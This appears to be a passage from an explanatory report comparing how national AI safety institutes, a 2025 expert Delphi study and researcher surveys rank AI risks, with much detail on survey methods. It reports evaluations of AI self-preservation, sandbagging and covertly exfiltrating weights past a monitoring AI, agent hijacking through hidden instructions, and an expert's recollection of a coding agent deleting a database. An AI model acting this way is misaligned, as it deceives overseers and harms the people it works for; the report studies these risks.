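In 2025, the year it took a narrower name, the institute expanded its work to include societal resilience. Its researchers planned to track overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and instability caused by many AI agents interacting. The work on overreliance covers the passive form of loss of control, although the heading "societal resilience" doesn't mention control.

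The autonomous systems team studies the active form. Its researchers use methods from nuclear safety and aviation to work out how control could fail. They split a dangerous ability into smaller ones and build a test for each. They built 50 tasks for self-replication. In one test, an AI system has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing. The team also plans to measure whether models try to preserve themselves, and whether they deliberately do badly on tests to hide their abilities.

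The AI Security Institute has a separate alignment team, which focuses on AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control. The team writes in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." The institute has also continued to work on social harms. In June 2026 it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

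The AI Security Institute gives reasons not to rank its priorities by how much it has published on each. It left the details of dual-use science out of the agenda, and it keeps some other methods and objectives secret because they are sensitive. Counting paragraphs would therefore make biological and chemical weapons look like a very low priority. The institute also warns on its Alignment Project website that some topics have more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them so far, not because they are more important.

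### The American centre

In June 2025, four months after the British institute changed its name, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI, while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

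NIST (2025) calls the centre industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, says the centre's tasks include developing security guidelines for AI systems, helping industry write voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Lutnick complained that national security had been an excuse for "censorship and regulations" for too long, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His complaint suggests a break with the previous administration. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, MacKenzie instead saw the same core mission under a new name. A few days before the announcement,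 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had described a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged and kept the word "safety" in its name.

The centre's remit includes foreign AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the Commerce Department's aim of finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". The centre has since evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST.

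None of these tasks is devoted to loss of control. The closest subject is the security of AI agents, which NIST has tested for hijacking. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Hijacking transfers control from the user to the attacker, so better defences against it would do little about a system that nobody can direct.

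### Singapore and India

In July 2026 Singapore's AI safety institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its chapter on risk assessment has sections on loss of control, on testing AI systems, and on their effects after release. The 2025 version defined loss of control to include both active and passive forms, so that definition is broader than the one in the corresponding section of the International AI Safety Report.

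*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records what a group of researchers agreed on, not the mandate of the institute that published it. It describes how its organisers took proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other frameworks, then revised them over several rounds of comments from conference participants. The repeated rounds resemble a Delphi study, but participants gave some comments in person, so they weren't anonymous, and the result is an agreed text instead of a set of scores. At least four of the 14 steering committee members, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, also had roles in the 2026 safety report, so the two documents' agreement on loss of control isn't independent.

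In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to "inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He also called for fair access to computing power and data. None of the report's eight sections lists a shortage of computing power as a risk, but a government that sees exclusion from AI as a danger could reasonably rank it near the top.

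### The priorities side by side

The table compares the published priorities of the UK and US institutes with the Singapore document and the safety report. An empty cell means the subject has no heading of its own, though it may still come up in the work.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Bias | Societal harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, crime, dual-use science | Autonomous systems; alignment team | – | Societal resilience; human influence |
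| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security threats in American and foreign AI | – | – | – |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 (risk assessment chapter) | – | Own section | – | Effects after release |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Four sections | Own section | Dropped after 2025 | Labour markets; human autonomy |

The table's column for bias is empty, but in the UN poll, far more experts were worried about discrimination than about unintended autonomous actions. If the table were a ranking, it would put these two risks in the opposite order.

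### Do mandates show what governments care about?

An institute's mandate is arguably better evidence of priorities than a survey. Survey respondents can call all 14 harms very serious without giving anything up, whereas an institute that hires people to test self-replication can't spend the same salaries on something else. Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people show what they value when choosing one thing means giving up another. On this view, the UK takes loss of control very seriously, regardless of how its officials might answer a survey.

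An institute's choices also depend on what other bodies do. The British institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it worse. It also considers whether a government research organisation is the best body to deliver the solution. The UK government argued when it set up the institute that only governments can run national security tests, because these need very sensitive information. Work on bias doesn't usually need state secrets, so universities and regulators can do much of it.

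A single agency's spending can give a misleading picture of its government's priorities. Suppose a government gives its AI institute £10 million for loss of control and nothing for bias, and gives its equality regulator £30 million for bias in AI. Someone who looked only at the institute would conclude that loss of control comes first, but the government spends three times as much on bias. Countries can also divide work between them, so a subject missing from one country's programme may appear in a partner's. The British institute deepened its partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

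Politics also affects mandates. The British institute says it has adjusted its programme in response both to changes in AI and its risks and to "government and international priorities". In the US, the renaming followed a change of president, and Lutnick defended it by arguing about regulation rather than citing new findings about which risks were worse. A mandate written for those reasons is evidence of what the government wants, but weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

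Researchers could test the two explanations with spending records from before and after each change. If a government had merely reassigned work on a risk, spending on it would fall at the institute and rise at another agency. If the government had stopped caring about the risk, total spending on it would fall. And if the institute was responding to evidence, its budget should change after major findings about AI, whether or not there had been an election.

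## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts

The national institutes and the safety report chose which risks to study but did not quantify them. Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia, asked 272 experts for numerical estimates. Their list included misalignment as a separate risk, unlike the UN and World Economic Forum surveys. The experts put the chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17%, but it was not among the top five risks for severity. "Catastrophe" has an unusual meaning in this study, however, and can include financial losses without any deaths.

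### Recruiting and questioning the panel

The researchers emailed people they knew of from conferences, publications and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited this way, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panel members came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves.

The three Delphi rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts could explain their ratings in writing. From the second round on, each form already contained the expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Overall, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

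Some experts did change their minds. After reading other comments, one revised a score for "competitive dynamics", the race between AI developers or states, because racing could lead companies to cut corners on safety. The researchers used large language models to help summarise the comments, and placed the summaries above the originals. One expert disputed a claim, quoted in a summary, that AI has no goals of its own. The summaries may have influenced how the panel saw the debate, but experts could check them against the original comments.

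### The severity scale

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, once for each of the two scenarios. Saeri and colleagues described every level in ten areas of harm. The table shows three of these areas, and the other seven are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
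|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse |

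If an expert gives the five levels the probabilities p₁ to p₅, the severity score is

S = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

The researchers then averaged these scores across everyone who had rated the risk.

Very different risks can get the same score. In an invented example, an expert gives one risk 5 points for negligible harm, 15 for minor, 30 for substantial, 30 for severe and 20 for catastrophic. The expert gives another risk 5, 5, 35, 50 and 5. Both score 3.45, although the expert considers a catastrophe four times as likely with the first.

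The score also isn't an expected loss, because each level covers financial losses about 100 times larger than the level below but counts as only one point more in the formula. Moving from $10,000 to $1 million therefore raises the score as much as moving from $1 billion to $100 billion.

### The five most severe risks

Under business as usual, Saeri and colleagues found the highest mean severity for these five risks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

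| Risk | Experts rating it | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. If every expert who rated dangerous capabilities had moved five of their 100 points down by one level, that risk would have tied with false information.

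The chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals still overlap. Sorting the risks by chance of catastrophe would put weapons and cyberattacks second and competitive dynamics behind power centralisation. MIT's interactive page, *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts them this way by default, so its order differs from the paper's. Experts could divide their points among several levels, and 21.5% is the average number of points they gave to the top one. The page incorrectly describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

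The study's most widely quoted result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. Random variation could also do this. The interval for false information, one of the five most severe risks, starts at 8.9%, so it may not belong among the 18.

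The researchers did not ask experts for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they advise against calculating it from the separate probabilities because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks were all independent, and 10% if they always occurred together.

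### Misalignment and dangerous capabilities

Experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, roughly the same as competitive dynamics and higher than false information. Misalignment still missed the top five for mean severity, so it must have received more points than false information at the lower levels of harm. Experts apparently thought misalignment could be disastrous but could also do relatively little damage before 2030.

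Their comments fit this pattern. One expert recalled an AI coding agent that deleted part of a company's database, and guessed that it caused a few thousand dollars of damage. The same expert also imagined an AI system running laboratory experiments and accidentally creating a virus that kills everyone. Another expert spread the points more evenly than they would have for a single superintelligence, because they expected many narrow systems to pursue slightly wrong goals over the next five years, such as maximising profit or user engagement.

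Saeri and colleagues report particularly strong disagreement over the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare. Experts can use past cases to estimate the risk from cybercrime, but they have none for an AI takeover. The individual estimates behind the 17% for misalignment may therefore vary widely, with, for example, many experts at 5% and a few at 80%.

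Under the list's definitions, the dangerous capabilities category includes harm from misaligned systems, and misalignment "may result in AI using dangerous capabilities", for example to deceive people or seek power. If a misaligned system hacked a power grid, an expert could reasonably count the disaster under either heading or both.

Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about this overlap. They write in a footnote that the list's designers sorted each risk under its most relevant heading, without treating the headings as mutually exclusive. But they say in the supplement that they chose the list partly because its designers meant the headings to be mutually exclusive, since experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate. The way the experts used the list is closer to the footnote's description. One expert justified a high rating for dangerous capabilities by citing deaths from AI-enhanced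 drones in the Russia–Ukraine war. Those drones are used as weapons, so by the researchers' own rule the deaths belong under weapons and cyberattacks.

With no item of its own, fear of losing control of AI is even harder to locate in the results. Experts brought it up, or something close to it, under at least five headings:

| Heading | What an expert described |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system seizing computing resources to pursue its own goals |
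| Competitive dynamics | A rogue AI taking down critical infrastructure |
| Governance failure | Developers racing towards AI that could lead to loss of control or extinction |
| Loss of human agency | Millions of AI agents that people depend on too much to switch off |
| Multi-agent risks | Coordinated AI systems acting faster than people can oversee them |

The 17% for misalignment leaves out fears about loss of control that experts recorded elsewhere and includes misalignment in systems that people could easily switch off, so it is not the panel's estimate for loss of control.

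### The same experts' top concerns

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm" over the next five years. Only three of the five most common choices are also among the five most severe risks.

| Place | By mean severity | By share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
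| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

No risk came close to being chosen by a majority of experts. With three choices per expert and 24 risks, the average risk could be chosen by at most 12.5% of experts, and the most frequently chosen risk had only about twice that share.

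Experts could vote for risks whose severity they hadn't rated, but this can't fully explain the difference. About 59 experts voted for dangerous capabilities. Even if all of them were among the 120 who had rated its severity, half of that group left it out of their top three. Misalignment got no more votes than that, so at least half of the 125 experts who rated its severity also left it out.

Two of the changes may be smaller than they look. False information, which in this study means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, dropped out of the top five, but deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality entered it. Both lists reflect the panel's worry about AI's effect on what people believe, a worry that the taxonomy divides among three headings.

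The biggest surprise was "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency. It ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more in a vote, or that experts may care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale is a plausible cause, because none of its ten areas covers loneliness, weaker judgement or dependence. An expert who thinks millions of people will stop thinking for themselves has no obvious place to record that harm, so they may give overreliance a low severity score even if they consider it one of the most important risks.

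Some experts also considered more than severity when they voted. One had "intentionally excluded" risks that governments and engineers would probably deal with soon, and chose overreliance because it develops quietly and is hard to reverse. Another picked loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it. These experts were judging where extra attention would do the most good, which the severity ratings don't measure. Other researchers could use the published data to compare the severity ratings and votes of the 111 people who rated overreliance. If the difference remained within that group, it would have to come from the questions rather than who answered them.

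### The order after mitigations

The ranking changes again in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, which assumes cost-effective precautions. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe changed as follows for the risks that Saeri and colleagues discuss most:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
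| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Environmental harm wasn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigations it ties for first place for catastrophe at 12%. Inequality and unemployment are at 11%, ahead of misalignment at 9%. Competitive dynamics drops from one of the top places to 7%.

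Environmental harm's lead of three percentage points over misalignment is uncertain because only 34 people rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. If answers varied equally for both risks, the margin of error for environmental harm would be almost twice that for misalignment, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

It's also unclear why some risks fell further than others. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high probability has more room to fall. They say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. The last column gives some support to the third explanation, since four of the five risks fell by a similar proportion, between 39% and 47%.

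The wording of the scenario may explain why competitive dynamics is the exception. The danger of a race is that companies and governments will skip precautions for fear of falling behind. A scenario in which they all make reasonable efforts assumes that much of this problem has been solved. The 7% may therefore be a poor measure of how hard it would be to get competitors to make those efforts.

The experts also had different mitigation efforts in mind. For misalignment, one expert counted on methods for catching AI systems that scheme against their operators, but expected much of the improvement to come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to tighten internal security. For power centralisation, another assumed that the mitigations would cover only safety and not competition law. A third objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry doesn't economise on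 safety. Saeri and colleagues had left out figures such as a share of national income because these could have anchored the answers. Six experts who tried out the survey took "cost-effective" to mean realistic measures for the near future.

The drop in severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this doesn't show that mitigations would work. Experts rated both scenarios, and anyone who believes precautions help at all would give a lower severity rating to the one with mitigations. One panellist asked how much of the difference came from people subtracting a round figure such as five or ten points.

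The 9% figure applies only if people have already worked to reduce misalignment, so it would be a mistake for a government to use it as a reason to give misalignment lower priority than environmental harm. If the experts are right that reasonable efforts would nearly halve the risk, that is an argument for making those efforts.

### Who is exposed and who should act

Experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk, and how responsible each was for addressing it. They considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors" such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. They judged information, finance and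 national security to be the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

Some experts rejected the majority view on responsibility. One compared AI developers to knife makers, who would sell blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another thought calling regulators responsible for AI fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime, since a regulator's job is to make someone else fix the problem. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreements like these are mostly about values. Better evidence about who is exposed to a risk would not settle who ought to deal with it.

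The researchers conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. This economic argument is reasonable, and several experts made it in their comments. The researchers didn't ask the experts which policies would work or what they would cost.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The top level of the scale includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, so experts who expect very different disasters can give a risk the same number of points. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they place on the same level, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

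In the survey's trial, the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year. But the survey covers five years, and some experts added up the losses over the whole period, so they treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic. That is only twice the $10 billion that some risks already exceed each year.

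One expert who did this wrote that cyberattacks involving AI were already costing more than $20 billion a year, and another made the same claim about financial scams. For these experts, today's crime would amount to a "catastrophe" by 2030 if it just continued at its present rate. A third pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would also reach the threshold, even if AI made society richer overall.

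The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore combines fears of mass death with expectations of expensive crime, and the published averages don't show how much each contributes. The new threshold also left a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin at $100 billion. One expert asked where to put a loss in between. Saeri and colleagues knew about the gap but decided that a sixth level would make the form harder to complete without adding much precision. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

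This weakens the study's comparison with other industries. The researchers argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing guidelines from American agencies responsible for dams. In MIT Sloan's announcement, Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, made the same point about nuclear power and aviation. But $100 billion in losses can come from millions of small frauds, while a burst dam is a single event that can kill everyone downstream. The comparison holds for an unknown number of the experts, those who had deaths in mind.

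The survey also lacked a baseline. Slattery (2026) announced the results in an online forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might have become part of existing dangers without making the world more dangerous.

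A panellist had raised a similar problem with an example from medicine. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The panellist asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that the most likely alternative would have prevented. The survey gave no rule, so experts who agreed on the facts could have answered differently. The lack of a rule matters most for problems that AI makes worse but didn't create, such as fraud, inequality and environmental damage. It matters less for misalignment, which wouldn't exist without AI.

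### AI welfare

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The 48 people who rated this risk found that difficult. One thought there was almost certainly nothing to worry about, but that if AI could suffer, its total suffering might far exceed that in factory farming. Others were thinking of harm to humans who wrongly believe AI is conscious.

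Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. They add that the scale probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. But they still include AI welfare when they say that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, although by their own account this result is sound for only 23.

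### The panel and its funder

Of the 211 panellists whose region the researchers recorded, 91 came from North America, 76 from Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The UN poll showed that concerns can differ by region. Saeri and colleagues accept that their sample isn't representative and suggest giving under-represented groups more weight in future. Reweighting this panel wouldn't help, because two people would have to represent all of Africa.

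Of the 227 experts with a recorded employer, more than two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 worked in government and nine worked at leading AI companies, so the study isn't a survey of governments. MIT says the panel included staff from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, so any agreement between the study and the British institute on a priority isn't entirely independent.

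The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 listed authors work there. A bank might welcome some of the findings, such as that finance is highly vulnerable and that AI developers bear more responsibility than most companies that use their products. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Experts answered anonymously and the data are public, so a distorted analysis would be easy to expose. Influence on the choice of questions would be harder to detect, but nothing in the published design suggests it.

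The way the panel formed is a more serious concern than its funding. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. That is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its estimates of how likely they are.

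## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

The 2025 Delphi study used the same wording to ask every expert to rate severity, so its results can't show how much the wording affected the ratings. In an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the organisers randomly gave people different versions of several questions, and some of these changes moved the average answer by decades.

### What the researchers worried about

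In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of those invited did. The invitation didn't mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply.

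About half the panel, 1,345 people, rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations were each at 73%, and worsening inequality was at 71%.

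Two of the scenarios involved misalignment. In the researchers' chart, which runs from most to least extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. The UN poll also ranked disinformation near the top and loss of control near the bottom, but it looked only 18 months ahead, and a short horizon can't explain the low rankings in the researchers' survey.

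The survey also asked the same respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean 9%. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths equals 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who multiplied probability by severity would probably rank extinction far above deepfakes.

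Respondents may have expected extinction to come after the 30 years, or pictured something milder than extinction. They may also have rated concern by how likely a scenario was. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show whether respondents found a scenario especially likely, disastrous or both.

The priority respondents gave alignment also depended on what they were asked. They read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system could follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result nobody wanted. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a results page from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, reports that 54% called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. A government could cite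 these results for or against funding alignment research.

### When will machines outperform people?

The largest wording effects were in questions about dates. Half the survey's respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that machines would do every task better than people. The other half estimated the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

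The two versions of the question produced different forecasts. The group that was given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the group that was given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. These answers should match, because someone who expects a 50% chance within 17 years should give a little more than 50% when asked about 20 years. The organisers had assigned people at random, so a difference in the groups' real opinions is unlikely to explain the gap. The same pattern appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

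Grace and colleagues don't explain the cause. One possibility is that asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that such a year exists, whereas asking about the next 10 years leaves people free to give a very low number.

The organisers combined the two versions by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The 2022 survey had given 2060. Wording alone doesn't explain the change to 2047, because even the version with the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

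Another 774 people were asked about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap is strange because jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should be able to do nearly every job.

The gap reflects more than a change of one word. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, then asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led people to give later dates.

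The difference between 2047 and 2116 matters a lot for a risk ranking, because a panel that expects such machines within 25 years has more reason to worry about controlling them than one that expects them in the next century. Here the same population of researchers gave both answers.

Adding an example to a survey question doesn't always change the answers. Everyone who rated the priority of AI safety research saw four examples of it, and a random half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI. The fifth example didn't change the results, and 70% overall wanted society to give the research more priority. An example as alarming as human extinction might still sway a panel.

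### The extinction questions

The survey also asked each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What causes the outcome | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

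The probability in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

The medians exaggerate this effect. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, and a median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives at least 10%. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. Two random groups of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference, so this rise is much weaker evidence of a framing effect than the 17-year gap in the dates.

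News outlets reported the results as a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, a headline that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised. The questions also covered disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, accepts that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that extinction may account for only a small part of the estimates.

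A separate experiment suggests that estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is presented. In research connected with a forecasting tournament, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave its answers as "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. The group received both the examples and the different answer format, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered.

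The 5% would mean very little if AI researchers were equally sensitive, but AI Impacts argues that they probably aren't. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who hadn't. These arguments are reasonable, but giving a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" version of the question would be a better test.

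Another common objection is that worried people were more likely to reply. Among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. The median therefore wasn't due to replies from committed AI safety researchers, though some other difference between the 15% who replied and the 85% who didn't could still have affected it.

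Researchers gave a different impression when asked an open-ended question. Responsible AI UK reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most, then sorted the answers by hand. According to the report's title, the survey suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat.

The two surveys' findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and still name disinformation as the biggest worry. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind, which may depend on recent news. With a closed question, even those who might never have raised the subject give a number. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and announced that the results were "coming soon".

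### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. In 2024, the OECD planned to compare its experts with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had already made a similar comparison in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. They made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others.

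The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to figures quoted by Grace and colleagues. The experts' median is rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap probably comes from a general outlook on disaster rather than from knowledge of AI.

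Recruitment may have widened the gap. According to a reader's comment under the announcement, which quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of this movement, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, consider AI a leading threat. A different sample of experts might have given a figure lower than 3%.

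Participants barely changed their minds over four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence carefully, since two groups that share what they know should move closer together. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. They support this by noting that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

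The overestimates are good evidence of bias. Making ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 is weaker evidence, because someone who correctly expected a danger to arrive in 2060 would do the same.

The format may have been part of the problem. One participant commented under the announcement that written threads were inadequate for such a complex subject and that calls would have worked better. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A Delphi study also relies on written comments that people read at different times, so its organisers can't assume that exchanging reasons will produce agreement.

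The institute also measured quality by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. A participant whose own opinion is close to the group's median will find it easier to guess that median, whether or not the group is right.

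### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, standard tests of a system's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
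|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
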